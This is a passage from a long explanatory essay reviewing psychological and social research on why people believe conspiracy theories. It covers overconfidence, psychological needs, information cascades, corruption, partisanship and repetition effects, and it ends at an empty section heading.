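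Puzzles with no solution avoid this problem, because everyone's true chance of success is zero. In *Exploring Meta-Reasoning Propositional Confidence in Conspiratorial Beliefs and Socio-Cognitive Polarization*, Salvi, Mielicki and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from 100 Americans who had been given 12 sets of three words and asked to find a fourth word that goes with all three. For "hound", "pressure" and "shot", the answer is "blood". Six of the sets had no answer, including the set "cone", "aid" and "preserve", but nobody told the participants. Before trying each puzzle, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to solve it.

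People who gave higher ratings to the impossible puzzles believed more strongly in COVID-19 conspiracy theories (r = 0.38), and the correlation was weaker for the solvable puzzles (r = 0.19). A habit of giving high ratings would have affected both kinds of puzzle, so it can't easily explain the difference. Careless answering might explain it, because people who clicked at random would rate both kinds alike and therefore rate the impossible ones too highly. The researchers excluded participants who answered too quickly or too rarely, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out in a sample of 100.

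None of these studies shows that overconfidence comes before conspiracy belief. People who become convinced they have seen through an official lie might well grow more confident in their judgement generally.

### How many people agree?

Believers also overestimate how many people share their beliefs, an error psychologists call false consensus. In studies by Pennycook and colleagues, conspiracy beliefs had majority support only 12% of the time, but believers thought they were in the majority 93% of the time. They overestimated agreement with their views more than fourfold, and the overestimates were especially large among people who were overconfident on the tests.

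A biased sample may contribute to this, as well as poor reasoning. Suppose Ana has discussed the weedkiller with ten people, and eight agreed that the company hid the tests. If those ten were a random sample of the public, she would have good grounds for thinking that most people agree with her. But some are friends who share her outlook, others she met in an online group about the company, and acquaintances who disagree have learned to change the subject. She mistakenly treats these ten as typical, which is easy to do because she never hears from the people who avoid the conversation.

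It is unclear how large the error is among the most committed believers. All the participants came from online research platforms, and PsyPost's *Conspiracy believers tend to overrate their cognitive abilities* notes that people who deeply distrust institutions may not volunteer for university research. Such people might be even further out of touch with majority opinion, or they might know very well that they are outnumbered and be proud of it.

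False consensus also bears on the idea that people adopt conspiracy theories to feel special. According to Neuroscience News, the findings count against explanations based on narcissism or a wish to appear unique. The link between overconfidence and belief held after adjustment for both, so these motives don't explain the link, but they could still influence belief separately. Believers' estimates of how many people agree with them are harder to reconcile with a wish to be unique, since a theory can hardly make someone feel special if they think most people already accept it.

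## Do people believe because a theory meets a need?

People may accept a conspiracy theory partly because it meets a psychological need. In 2017, the psychologists Karen Douglas, Robbie Sutton and Aleksandra Cichocka proposed that conspiracy theories attract people with unmet needs for certainty (epistemic needs), for safety and control (existential needs) or for a good image of themselves and their group (social needs).

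Believing in murderous officials can make people feel safer, because people can act against a known enemy, which can make it less frightening than blind chance. Bowes, Costello and Tasimi (2023), in *The Conspiratorial Mind*, give the example of someone who thinks the American government organised the September 11 attacks and can therefore hope to prevent another by voting for the right politicians. Believing in a plot can also protect a person's self-image, since it is less embarrassing to be cheated than to fail, and a single plot can explain many puzzling facts at once.

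### How a wish could shape a belief

People can't simply choose to believe whatever would comfort them. If needs affect belief, they probably do so through motivated reasoning, which aims at the conclusion a person wants rather than at an accurate one. In an invented example, Helen has lost her job as a sales manager. The company blames her poor results, but she would rather think that her boss and a colleague plotted to get rid of her.

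Her wish might affect what she looks for. She might ask former colleagues whether the boss had favourites, but never compare her sales with anyone else's. Her wish might also affect how she interprets what she finds, so that a closed-door meeting looks sinister and a bad appraisal looks like preparation for the plot.

She might also apply a stricter standard of proof to claims she dislikes. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. Helen accepts the plot once she thinks of a motive for it, but would want to see the full sales records before accepting that she did badly.

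Even someone who judges each piece of evidence fairly can favour a conclusion by choosing when to stop looking. Suppose the company's many employees are evenly divided over whether there was a plot. If Helen asks five at random, there is a 50% chance that most will agree with her. If she instead stops as soon as those who agree outnumber those who disagree, and gives up after five, her chance of ending with a majority on her side rises to 69%. She is biased if she treats a majority as settling the question but a minority as a reason to keep an open mind.

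Any definite answer, by contrast, would satisfy a need for certainty. Someone who hates not knowing should therefore accept the first adequate explanation, which will often be the official one. Biddlestone and colleagues cite a 2017 finding that fits this prediction. People who wanted definite answers were more inclined to believe in conspiracies only when the situation was uncertain and a conspiracy explanation came readily to mind.

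Helen's behaviour does not prove that she has such a motive, since someone with good reason to distrust the boss might ask the same questions. Researchers have therefore tried to measure the needs themselves, mostly with questionnaires.

### What the correlations show

Biddlestone and colleagues analysed 971 results from 279 studies with 137,406 participants. Conspiracy belief correlated at 0.14 with epistemic needs, 0.16 with existential needs and 0.16 with social needs. Each kind of need therefore accounts for only 2% to 3% of the variation in belief.

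The results also varied widely between studies. For each kind of need, the standard deviation of the underlying correlations was larger than the average correlation. If those correlations follow a bell curve, more than 16% of them are negative, meaning that people with the unmet need believed less. Removing a few outliers brought the standard deviation only slightly below the average. The researchers also calculated ranges where the result of a future study would probably fall, and about 90% of these included both negative and positive values.

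The figure for epistemic needs is a poor measure of the need for certainty because it also covers intuitive thinking, weak reasoning and low intelligence. Biddlestone and colleagues acknowledge that abilities are not strictly motives. The desire for structure and definite answers, a more direct measure, correlated with conspiracy belief at only 0.05, which was not distinguishable from zero. The correlation was 0.09 when they analysed this desire separately from the other needs.

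Bowes and colleagues pooled 170 studies with 158,473 participants and reported results for 52 traits and attitudes. The table lists some that they classed as needs. Collective narcissism is the belief that one's group is exceptional but others don't recognise it.

| Kind of need | Measure | Correlation with conspiracy belief |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Intolerance of ambiguity | 0.25 |
| Epistemic | Desire for definite answers | 0.10 |
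| Existential | Belief that the world is dangerous | 0.39 |
| Existential | Perceived existential threat | 0.34 |
| Existential | Powerlessness | 0.28 |
| Existential | Anxiety | 0.19 |
| Existential | Sense of control | −0.17 |
| Social | Seeing other groups as threatening | 0.56 |
| Social | Collective narcissism | 0.34 |
| Social | Individual narcissism | 0.22 |
| Social | Need to feel unique | 0.16 |
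| Social | Self-esteem | −0.09 |

Belief in conspiracy theories correlates most strongly with opinions about the world and other people, and less strongly with feelings such as anxiety and low self-esteem. Biddlestone and colleagues likewise found stronger links with external threats, such as a dangerous world, than with internal ones, such as anxiety. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, published a third meta-analysis, *Meta-Analysis of Psychological, Cognitive and Personality Correlates*. The effects were moderate for perceived threats and collective narcissism, small for anxiety and stress, and negligible for self-esteem.

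This pattern is awkward for the needs account. If people turned to conspiracy theories to relieve distress, one would expect distress itself to be among the best predictors. But a person who sees the world as full of dangerous people already accepts much of what a typical conspiracy theory asserts. The overlap is greatest for the correlation of 0.56. Some of the studies measured conspiracy belief with questions such as whether Jews aspire to dominate the world, and anyone who thinks so obviously sees Jews as a threat. (That correlation is also imprecise, since it comes from only five studies.)

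Research from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic gives another reason to suspect overlap. Biddlestone and colleagues found that external threats correlated with conspiracy belief at 0.20 in studies unrelated to COVID-19, but only 0.02 in studies of the pandemic. In the pandemic studies, people who saw the virus as a threat were generally no more likely, and sometimes less likely, to believe that it was a hoax or that someone had made it deliberately. Someone who thinks a virus is a hoax has no reason to fear it. Perceived threat may therefore go with conspiracy belief mainly when the theory implies that the threat is real. But the pandemic results came from very few studies.

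### Pride in one's group, and resentment on its behalf

Collective narcissism has a more specific connection to conspiracy theories than most of the other needs. In 2010, a plane crash near Smolensk in Russia killed the Polish president and dozens of officials, and some Poles believe that Russia brought the plane down. For a person who thinks Poland is a great nation that the world ignores, this theory explains the lack of recognition. According to the theory, Poland has powerful enemies, and their efforts to harm it show how important it is.

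Golec de Zavala, Bierwiaczonek and Ciesielski (2022), in *An interpretation of meta-analytical evidence for the link between collective narcissism*, pooled 33 samples and found an average correlation of 0.34 between collective narcissism and conspiracy belief, the same as Bowes and colleagues found. Pride in one's group without the resentment of collective narcissism did not correlate with conspiracy belief (r = 0.00). So any need that matters here must be more defensive than wanting to think well of one's group.

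The link was strongest, at 0.42, for theories about plots by a named group, such as Russians or immigrants. It was 0.35 for theories that vaguely defined powerful people were plotting to exploit a threat such as the pandemic, and 0.17 for a general tendency to believe in conspiracies, including theories about Princess Diana and the moon landings.

National resentment has no obvious connection to doubts about the moon landings. Golec de Zavala and colleagues suggest that people are uncomfortable believing that their group is great but that nobody notices, so they want a belief that restores a sense of order, and almost any tidy explanation can do that. This is possible, but the same explanation would fit almost any combination of beliefs. The higher figure for named groups has a simpler explanation, because someone who thinks other nations belittle Poland probably has a low opinion of Russia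 already. The figure of 0.17 is less open to this objection, so it is a better guide to whether group resentment makes people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Most of these studies questioned people only once, and Biddlestone and colleagues found no experiments on needs concerning the group. Golec de Zavala and colleagues themselves offer another explanation, that the same politicians promote both national grievance and conspiracy theories. Followers could pick up both from the same speeches, without either belief causing the other.

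### Does losing control make people see plots?

The need for control is a good test case because experimenters have tried to change people's sense of control directly. In 2008, Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky asked some people to recall an incident they couldn't control and others to recall one they could. The first group was more likely to suspect a conspiracy in short stories, such as one about an employee who misses a promotion after a burst of emails between the boss and a colleague. In related experiments, people who lacked control also saw more objects in pictures of random noise. The need for control seemed to explain both illusory patterns and conspiracy theories.

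Later experiments have mostly failed to support this. Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder reported seven experiments in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018). They threatened participants' sense of control and then measured magical thinking in three experiments, conspiracy beliefs in one, paranormal beliefs in one and agency detection in two. They found no effect on any of these, and their statistical analysis showed that the data fitted no effect better than an effect. When they reanalysed an earlier meta-analysis of such experiments, they found strong signs that researchers had more readily published experiments that found an effect than those that didn't.

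Only one of the seven experiments concerned conspiracy beliefs, but a 2020 meta-analysis by Ana Stojanov and Jamin Halberstadt combined 15 studies with 8,618 participants, according to Bowes and colleagues. Participants made to feel less in control believed in conspiracies more than the high-control group did, by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the difference is real, a randomly chosen person from the low-control group would believe more than one from the high-control group about 51% of the time. Even at the upper end of the margin of error (0.11 standard deviations), the figure would be only 53%.

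Stojanov and Halberstadt did find one exception, a reliable effect on belief in specific conspiracy theories, as opposed to conspiracy mentality. General suspicion might be harder to shift, or this might be a chance result, which becomes more likely when researchers divide their data into groups.

A defender of the needs account can reply that the experiments barely changed anyone's sense of control. Remembering a missed train is very different from losing a home, and van Elk and Lodder themselves doubt that such memory tasks work. If they are right, the failed experiments are weak evidence about people whose lives really are out of control, but Whitson and Galinsky's positive result with the same kind of task is also harder to trust.

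Surveys can measure how much control people feel they have in daily life, which short experiments hardly affect. Biddlestone and colleagues found that a lack of personal control correlated with conspiracy belief at only 0.04, or 0.06 when they analysed it alone. A lack of control over politics and society correlated more strongly, at about 0.2. They conclude that feeling powerless in public life may matter more than feeling powerless at home or at work.

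That is plausible, but conspiracy beliefs could also produce this sense of powerlessness. Anyone who thinks that small secret groups run world politics will probably feel that voting achieves little. The belief gives them no similar reason to doubt that they can manage their work or household, so this explanation predicts the same difference between the two kinds of control.

Experiments on other needs have not produced strong effects either. Only 48 of the studies that Biddlestone and colleagues pooled were experiments, and their effects were roughly half the size of those in the correlational studies. The researchers describe the overall experimental effect as "very small", their label for correlations of about 0.05. The experiments showed no reliable effect for external threats or social needs.

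### Which comes first?

Studies that follow people over time avoid the problem of weak manipulations, because life sometimes changes people's circumstances more than an experimenter could. Elianne Albath and colleagues used a large New Zealand survey that questioned the same adults every year from 2019 to 2022. *Chronic unmet psychological needs are linked to stronger conspiracy beliefs* (Dolan, 2025) describes their results. People who generally felt less control or belonging held stronger conspiracy beliefs throughout. The researchers also separated these lasting differences from changes within each person. When someone's sense of control or belonging fell, their conspiracy belief tended to be slightly stronger the following year.

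This supports the needs account, because the unmet need came before the change in belief. But the survey years included the pandemic, when restrictions might have first made people feel less in control and later made them more suspicious of the government. The researchers also measured conspiracy belief with a single statement, so they could not distinguish a new belief in plots from a general loss of trust.

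Two other results fit the account less well. Changes in self-esteem did not predict changes in conspiracy belief, and people whose sense of meaning in life had risen held stronger conspiracy beliefs a year later. Albath had expected the opposite. Perhaps some people find purpose in uncovering hidden truths, but then the gain in meaning should come with or after the belief, not a year before it.

If conspiracy theories meet needs, believers should feel better after adopting them. Liekefett, Christ and Becker tested this in two longitudinal studies of anxiety, dislike of uncertainty and existential threat, and neither found that believing brought relief. In one, people whose conspiracy beliefs had grown stronger scored higher on these measures later. The other found no such change.

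The two meta-analyses describe this work differently. Biddlestone and colleagues cite it as evidence that conspiracy beliefs result from anxiety and threat and also increase them. Bowes and colleagues cite it as evidence that anxiety and sensitivity to threat do not seem to come before belief. The disagreement probably arises because Liekefett and colleagues made two comparisons. In one, people who were more anxious on average also believed more, but a difference between people cannot show whether anxiety or belief came first, so Bowes and colleagues' reading is safer.

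The lack of relief does not refute the needs account. People often do things that fail to satisfy the need behind them, as when a lonely person scrolls through photos of other people's parties. Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka's proposal was about what draws people to conspiracy theories, and people could be drawn by the hope of relief even if they don't get it. But without relief, researchers lose one of the main ways of showing that a need contributes to belief.

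### Explanation or redescription?

Saying that Helen drank because she was thirsty explains something because thirst is distinct from drinking. It starts before she drinks, goes away afterwards, and could have been quenched by juice as well as water. Saying that someone believes in plots because they "need to see the world as dangerous" adds little by comparison. Unless researchers can identify that need without asking about plots or dangerous people, it may only be the same belief described in other words.

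The needs account also risks explaining too much. According to PsyPost's *Why do people believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), Bowes was surprised that about 90% of the 52 variables in the meta-analysis predicted conspiracy belief. When so many variables correlate with a belief, one more correlation is weak support for any particular theory about its cause. Proponents can also interpret very different results as signs of a need. A fall in belonging might leave a gap for a theory to fill, while a rise in meaning might reflect enjoyment of the search for truth. If the account would have been supported by either a fall or a rise, then observing one of them is only weak evidence for it.

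Some of the supposed needs may also be accurate perceptions. Political alienation and anomie, the sense that society is breaking down, were among the most consistent predictors of conspiracy belief in Biddlestone and colleagues' analysis. A person in a corrupt state may score high on both because she has noticed how officials behave. She might suspect official plots for the same reason, without any wish for comfort.

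Proponents such as Biddlestone and colleagues argue that needs predict conspiracy belief better than general personality traits do. They are right. In Bowes and colleagues' results, traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness all correlated with belief at less than 0.1. But needs could predict belief better without causing it, since overlap between the questionnaires would also improve prediction. Biddlestone and colleagues also suggest that threat may encourage belief and that belief may in turn make the world seem more threatening. This would fit most of the evidence, although experiments have so far found little sign that threat encourages belief.

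Their most persuasive reply is that conspiracy theories appeal less to people who can meet the same need in another way, just as juice would make Helen less interested in water if she were thirsty. Biddlestone and colleagues describe experiments by Kai-Tak Poon and colleagues (2020), in which social exclusion increased conspiracy beliefs. When the researchers also led people to feel competent and moral, exclusion had less effect. That result is hard to attribute to overlapping questionnaires, because feeling competent has no obvious bearing on whether anyone is plotting. It suggests that a threat to people's self-image can make conspiracy theories more attractive, at least briefly.

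It is less clear that the same need explains why people hold such beliefs for years. Researchers could test this with programmes that assign lasting help at random, such as two years of guaranteed income. If recipients became more secure and then less inclined to believe in plots, that would support the needs account. But help from a government might also give recipients a reason to trust that government. A better study would therefore include help from a private charity and measure belief in theories about groups unconnected with either donor. If security itself matters, recipients should become less suspicious of those groups too.

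## How far do trust, other people and available information explain belief?

Almost nobody has personally checked who carried out the September 11 attacks or what is in a vaccine. People rely on what others tell them, so someone could come to believe in a plot just by hearing false things from people they trust, without any unmet need or unusual error.

### Too little information, and the wrong kind

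In *Conspiracy Theories: Causes and Cures*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2009) give the best-known version of the view that conspiracy beliefs can be a sensible response to poor information. They borrow the term "crippled epistemology" from the political scientist Russell Hardin, who used it to describe extremists who know little and have much of it wrong. Someone who thinks that Israel was behind the September 11 attacks may be responding sensibly to what he has heard, even if the belief is preposterous given what the wider society knows. Sunstein and Vermeule reject mental illness as a general explanation because whole communities hold such theories.

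Sunstein and Vermeule consider only conspiracy theories that are false, harmful and unjustified by the information available in society as a whole. By definition, then, anyone who believes such a theory must lack some of that information or misjudge it. Sunstein and Vermeule also claim that believers usually lack information. Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, accuses them of equivocating, because they sometimes write as if all conspiracy theories were objectionable. If he is right, their account may not apply to someone who suspected the White House in 1972.

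Sunstein and Vermeule concede in a footnote that many extremists became or stayed extreme after hearing a great deal from various sides. A lack of information can't explain those people's beliefs.

### How sensible people copy a mistake

Sunstein and Vermeule's main explanation of how theories spread is the information cascade, in which people reasonably copy those who spoke before them. Suppose a factory burns down, and townspeople decide one after another whether the owner arranged it. At first they think arson and accident are equally likely. Each person has a private clue, such as an overheard remark, that points to the right answer two times in three. Each also hears what earlier people decided, but not why. When the evidence is tied, a person follows their own clue.

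The fire was an accident. The first person follows her clue. The second person also follows his own clue, since it either agrees with hers or leaves the evidence tied. The third person can therefore infer both clues from their choices. If both said arson, she says arson too, even if her own clue points to an accident, because it is outnumbered two to one. She would say arson whatever her clue was, so the fourth person learns nothing about it from her choice. He is in the same position she was, and so is everyone after him.

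The first two clues are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. The rest of the time they cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The chance that the town settles on the false answer is therefore

(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

If tied people flip a coin, as in Sunstein and Vermeule's own example, the figure is 2/7, or about 29%.

Nobody in this town reasons badly. A person who joins the cascade is right 80% of the time, compared with 67% for someone who relies only on a private clue. But most of what the townspeople know goes unused. If 25 of them had written down their clues before talking, the majority would have been right about 96% of the time.

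But a rational cascade doesn't explain why believers are so certain. Someone who understood the process would know that the thousandth person to say arson had added no evidence beyond the first two. Those two clues justify odds of only 4 to 1, and one good witness could outweigh them. Someone who mistook 20 followers for 20 independent clues would put the odds at over a million to one. This mistake is easy to make because people seldom say when they are relying on others' judgment.

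Other social pressures could add to the effect. In a reputational cascade, people hide their doubts so that their friends won't think they're gullible. In group polarization, people who already lean one way become more extreme after talking to each other. Sunstein and Vermeule cite a finding that French citizens trusted the United States much less after discussing foreign aid. Doubters may also leave, which raises the group's average confidence even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if five members are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% sure of a plot, their average is 70%. If the two least convinced leave, the average rises to 80%.

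*Conspiracy Theories and Stylized Facts*, a reply to Sunstein and Vermeule, argues that their explanation of why conspiracy theories are popular is implausible. Sunstein and Vermeule offer little direct evidence for it, and much of what they cite concerns other subjects, such as urban legends. They present the belief that government laboratories produced the AIDS virus as a real example of a cascade, but they don't trace who copied whom. Many people could instead have come to believe it separately because they distrusted the government.

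### Do larger networks correct mistakes?

*Growing a Bayesian Conspiracy Theorist* (Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch, 2017) examines whether people lose their false beliefs when they can talk to more of the world. It uses an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many "agents" follow simple rules. Each agent tries to work out how often a coin lands heads, and the true answer is 50%. An agent starts with some noisy readings, which scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and forms an estimate and a level of confidence. It then talks to agents within its reach and treats their estimates as new data under Bayes' rule.

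Agents listen only to others whose estimates lie within 1.5 standard deviations of their own, and they drop contacts outside that range. Suppose an agent thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, with a standard deviation of 10 points. It will listen to anyone who says between 45% and 75%, which includes the truth. After it has talked to several agents who also say about 60%, its standard deviation might shrink to 4 points. It will then listen only to estimates between 54% and 66%, and will ignore everyone who thinks the coin is fair. (An agent with no suitable contacts left becomes less confident, and so starts to listen more widely.)

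Madsen and colleagues compared a small network, in which agents could search 10 of 100 units, with a large one, in which they could search 80. The spread of beliefs did not differ significantly. In both networks, some agents moved towards the truth and others stayed wrong. But agents in the large network became more confident, whether they were right or wrong, because those with unusual estimates could find more agents with similar ones. Similarly, someone who thinks the earth is flat may be alone in his village but can find thousands of allies online. Madsen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion in *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers* (2018).

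The paper describes its agents as fully rational, which is too generous. Bayes' rule does not justify ignoring a witness for disagreeing. The agents also treat each conversation as fresh evidence, even though a neighbour's estimate may already include what they told that neighbour earlier. The same double counting makes people overconfident in a cascade. The model does establish that people could become certain of something false without any special attraction to conspiracy theories, and that a mild and very common preference for like-minded company could be enough.

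### Corrupt governments and broken trust

Agents in the model differ only in the readings and contacts they get. Real people also differ in how their governments have treated them. Suppose 30% of large public contracts are rigged in one country and 3% in another. Someone in each country hears a rumour about one of these contracts. Such a rumour is three times as likely if the contract is rigged as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the person in the first country should be about 56% sure that the contract is rigged, and the person in the second only about 8%.

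People believe more conspiracy theories in countries where officials are more corrupt. Alper (2023), in *There are higher levels of conspiracy beliefs in more corrupt countries*, found this in four studies, each covering 21 to 25 countries. Hornsey and Pearson (2022), in *Cross-national differences in willingness to believe conspiracy theories*, reviewed other research and reached the same conclusion. They also found higher belief in poorer and more collectivist countries, but only limited evidence on economic inequality and authoritarian government. In *Public sector corruption is fertile ground for conspiracy beliefs*, Cordonier et al. (2024) report that the link with corruption held across 26 countries after they adjusted for democracy, press freedom, unemployment, homicide, inequality and human development.

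In *Belief in science-related conspiracy theories is not just a matter of knowledge*, López-Navarro and Santos-Requejo (2025) analysed answers from 37,079 people in 38 countries, mostly European, about two theories, one of which was that governments made viruses in laboratories to control people's freedom. A country's score on an index of democracy accounted for 62% of the differences between countries. But they warn that democracy is strongly correlated with wealth and control of corruption. It therefore seems safe to say that badly governed countries have more believers, but it is unclear which part of bad government is responsible.

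Experience of corruption also justifies some suspicions better than others. In one of the surveys in *Free from conspiracies* (2025), 44,458 people in 52 countries rated the claim that COVID-19 was a hoax invented by interest groups for financial gain. People in less free countries tended to believe it more. Someone who has watched local officials take bribes has good reason to suspect corruption in the next road contract, but much less reason to think that doctors worldwide are inventing a disease. People who make that leap may be generalising too far, or they may no longer trust any source that could correct them.

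*Free from conspiracies* also reports an experiment with 246 people in Poland. Some spent three minutes describing rules that left them no choice and made them feel more restricted than people elsewhere. Others described policies that gave them options, and a control group wrote nothing. Average agreement that scientists cover up the dangers of vaccines was 4.44 on a 7-point scale among those who wrote about restrictions, 3.65 in the control group and 2.66 among those who wrote about options.

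The gap between the two writing groups is more than one standard deviation, about 20 times the average effect in experiments on personal control. It is hard to believe that three minutes of writing changed such stable beliefs so much. People who had just listed their complaints against the authorities may still have been expressing those complaints when they answered the questionnaire. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence that a lack of freedom produces lasting belief in conspiracy theories.

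Within a country, some groups have better reasons for distrust than others. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied hundreds of Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld both their diagnosis and treatment. *Health conspiracy theories* (Kisa and Kisa, 2025) reviews American surveys on a conspiracy theory about the origin of AIDS. In 1999–2000, 27.8% of Black respondents and 23.6% of Hispanic respondents believed it; in 2003, 34.1% and 21.9% did. The theory is false, but a person who knew about Tuskegee could not dismiss it on the grounds that health officials would never do such a thing. However, these surveys don't show that people who knew more about past abuses were more likely to believe the theory.

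If distrust causes belief in conspiracy theories, restoring trust should reduce that belief, but so far it mostly hasn't. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (2025), a review of attempts to curb misinformation, concludes that efforts to raise trust have had minimal effects on beliefs, and little if any effect on behaviour even when trust rose. Kisa and Kisa describe a trial in which 1,017 American adults saw either an infographic about how science works or a control image. The infographic slightly increased trust in science, but it reduced belief in misinformation only indirectly, through trust. Such indirect effects are as hard to interpret here as in the coin experiments. However, a picture or a reassuring message can't be expected to undo decades of experience, so a fairer test would be to make an institution behave better and see whether suspicion falls.

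### Parties and their leaders

Many people trust one set of politicians and distrust another, so they hear and accept different accusations. The best evidence comes from experiments on leaders' statements. In a study published in 2021, the political scientist Katherine Clayton and colleagues randomly assigned some Americans to read tweets in which Donald Trump attacked the integrity of elections. The tweets reduced trust in elections among people who approved of Trump and increased their belief that elections are rigged. A leader's accusation can therefore cause suspicion among followers, at least for a while.

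Surveys are harder to interpret. *A gateway conspiracy?* (2022) found that people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 were more likely to believe six months later that fraud had tainted the 2020 presidential election. The paper interprets this as a sign that believing one theory makes people more open to others, and the result held after statistical adjustment for several alternative explanations. But followers of the same politicians could have adopted each idea when it appeared, without the first leading to the second.

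*Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories and Misinformation About COVID-19* (2021) found that average scores for conspiracy belief were highest in the Philippines (5.83) and the United States (5.19) and lowest in Canada (3.95) and New Zealand (3.86). The researchers had predicted more belief in countries with polarised politics and media. But the countries also differ in many other ways, and the study included too few of them to separate the possible causes.

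Robson and colleagues found that political liberals were better at telling verified conspiracies from unverified ones, but such a result can depend on which theories a study includes. A list with many scandals under Republican presidents, such as Watergate and Iran–Contra, would give American liberals an advantage because they have more reason to remember those scandals.

Political orientation also matters less in some countries than in others. Alper and Imhoff (2023), in *Suspecting Foul Play When It Is Objectively There*, used data from more than 20,000 people in 23 countries. According to López-Navarro and Santos-Requejo, they found that ideology helped to explain conspiracy belief only in the less corrupt countries. This would make sense if people of every party notice corruption once there is enough of it. In two of Alper's four studies on education, less educated people believed more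 in conspiracy theories only in countries with low corruption, but the other two studies did not find this pattern.

### Hearing it again

People tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) tested whether this effect applies to conspiracy theories. In the study, 296 Americans first rated how interesting they found 36 statements, half about conspiracies and half false trivia. They then rated the truth of these statements and 36 new ones, from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true").

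| Average truth rating | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy statements | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| Trivia statements | 2.80 | 2.95 |

Repetition raised belief in both conspiracy statements and trivia. In an earlier experiment by Béna and colleagues, the effect was about four times larger for trivia, but participants had found the trivia more plausible to begin with. Bowes and Fazio matched the two kinds of statement for plausibility and concluded that repetition affects them about equally. Their evidence for equality is weak, since the increase was still nearly twice as large for trivia. They found no reliable difference in their main analysis, but a very small one in a secondary analysis that they had not preregistered.

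The increase for conspiracy statements was 0.08 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Multiplying this by the hundreds of times a person might see a theory online could overstate the effect, because later exposures may add less than the first. Clifford and Sullivan found that rating a theory three times had much the same effect as rating it once. Repetition also affected strong believers and sceptics to a similar degree, so it could explain why some people believe and others don't only if some see the theories much more often.

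Persuasive material seems to do more than repetition alone. In the study by van Prooijen and colleagues, people who read the article encouraging suspicion had an average belief of 2.64 in well-known theories, compared with 2.36 for those who read the dismissive article. There was no neutral article, however, so the dismissive one may have lowered belief instead. In a trial that Kisa and Kisa describe, 8,001 people in Britain and the United States saw either misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines or factual information. The misinformation reduced the intention to get vaccinated by about 6% in both countries.

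Fiction may have less influence. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, found no increase in conspiracy belief among people who had just watched an episode of *The X-Files*, a television series about a government cover-up of alien visits. But their first study had only 37 viewers and 41 people in the control group, so it had about a 40% chance of missing an effect of half a standard deviation.

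Social media's contribution is harder to estimate. Kisa and Kisa cite one analysis in which rumours about the Zika virus had three times as many shares as verified stories, and a survey of patients in which those who relied on non-professional sources believed more health myths. But people may share a rumour to mock it, and people who already distrust doctors will look for information elsewhere. Hunt Allcott and colleagues avoided these problems with an experiment. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and had a random group deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on overall political knowledge, and it may have slightly reduced belief in false stories circulating online. This doesn't suggest that Facebook was the main source of such beliefs, although six weeks may be too short to reverse the effects of years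 of use.

### Do people mean what they say?

All these explanations assume that people believe what they say they believe. Sunstein and Vermeule suggest that many conspiracy theories may be "quasi-beliefs", which have few consequences for the people who hold them, are perhaps fun to hold and don't guide action. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier defends a similar idea in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. One of his examples is the theory, popular in 2016, that leading Democrats were abusing children in a Washington pizzeria. One man went there with a rifle to rescue the children. Other believers left the restaurant bad reviews online, which isn't how people would normally respond if they thought children were being held there.

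Mercier argues that people often adopt conspiracy theories to justify what they already feel or want to do. Someone who is frightened of injections, for example, may welcome a more respectable reason to refuse a vaccine. The philosopher Dan Williams adds that groups reward members who supply these justifications, and that professing something outsiders find absurd can signal loyalty because the speaker loses the outsiders' respect. On Williams's account, the beliefs may well be sincere, since people are more persuasive when they have come to believe what they say.

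Some people give survey answers they don't believe. In 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's first inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. The answer was obvious, but 15% of Trump voters chose Trump's crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Most of the 15% presumably chose it to show support for Trump.

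The political scientist Adam Berinsky looked for the same behaviour in answers about political rumours, such as the claim that officials helped with the September 11 attacks, and found little of it. In the seven-country experiment on indirect questions, people admitted to fewer conspiracy beliefs when asked outright, the opposite of what we would expect if they were pretending to believe. These results suggest that few people pretend to believe when they talk to researchers. This does little to weaken Williams's account, since a sincere belief can still appeal to people because their friends approve of it.

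The evidence from behaviour is mixed. In the American surveys on the origin of AIDS, believers were no less likely than others to take part in medical research. In another study that Kisa and Kisa review, of 226 older adults at risk of HIV, believers in AIDS conspiracy theories were more likely than others to have had an HIV test, while people who distrusted the government were less likely. Getting tested is consistent with believing such a theory, because someone who suspects that the government spread a virus has a good reason to find out whether he has it.

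However, Kisa and Kisa report a survey of 45,772 people in 66 countries in which believers complied less with public health measures during the pandemic. Mercier could reply that people who disliked the measures wanted an excuse to ignore them. The vaccine trial is harder to explain this way, because random assignment should have made the two groups about equally reluctant at the start. But the trial measured intentions, which people don't always act on.

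Sunstein and Vermeule argue that a few believers can do great harm even if most do nothing. They cite the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, whose perpetrators shared conspiracy beliefs about the government. They also say that false rumours of plots have often set off racial violence. Mercier argues instead that people already prepared to attack their neighbours look for rumours that excuse it. Both explanations could be true of the same riot if a few people wanted violence from the start and the rest joined because of the rumour.

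Failing to act on a belief is weak evidence that someone doesn't hold it sincerely. Many smokers sincerely believe that smoking kills, and someone convinced that the CIA murdered President Kennedy has no obvious way to act on that belief.

### Why do people with the same information differ?

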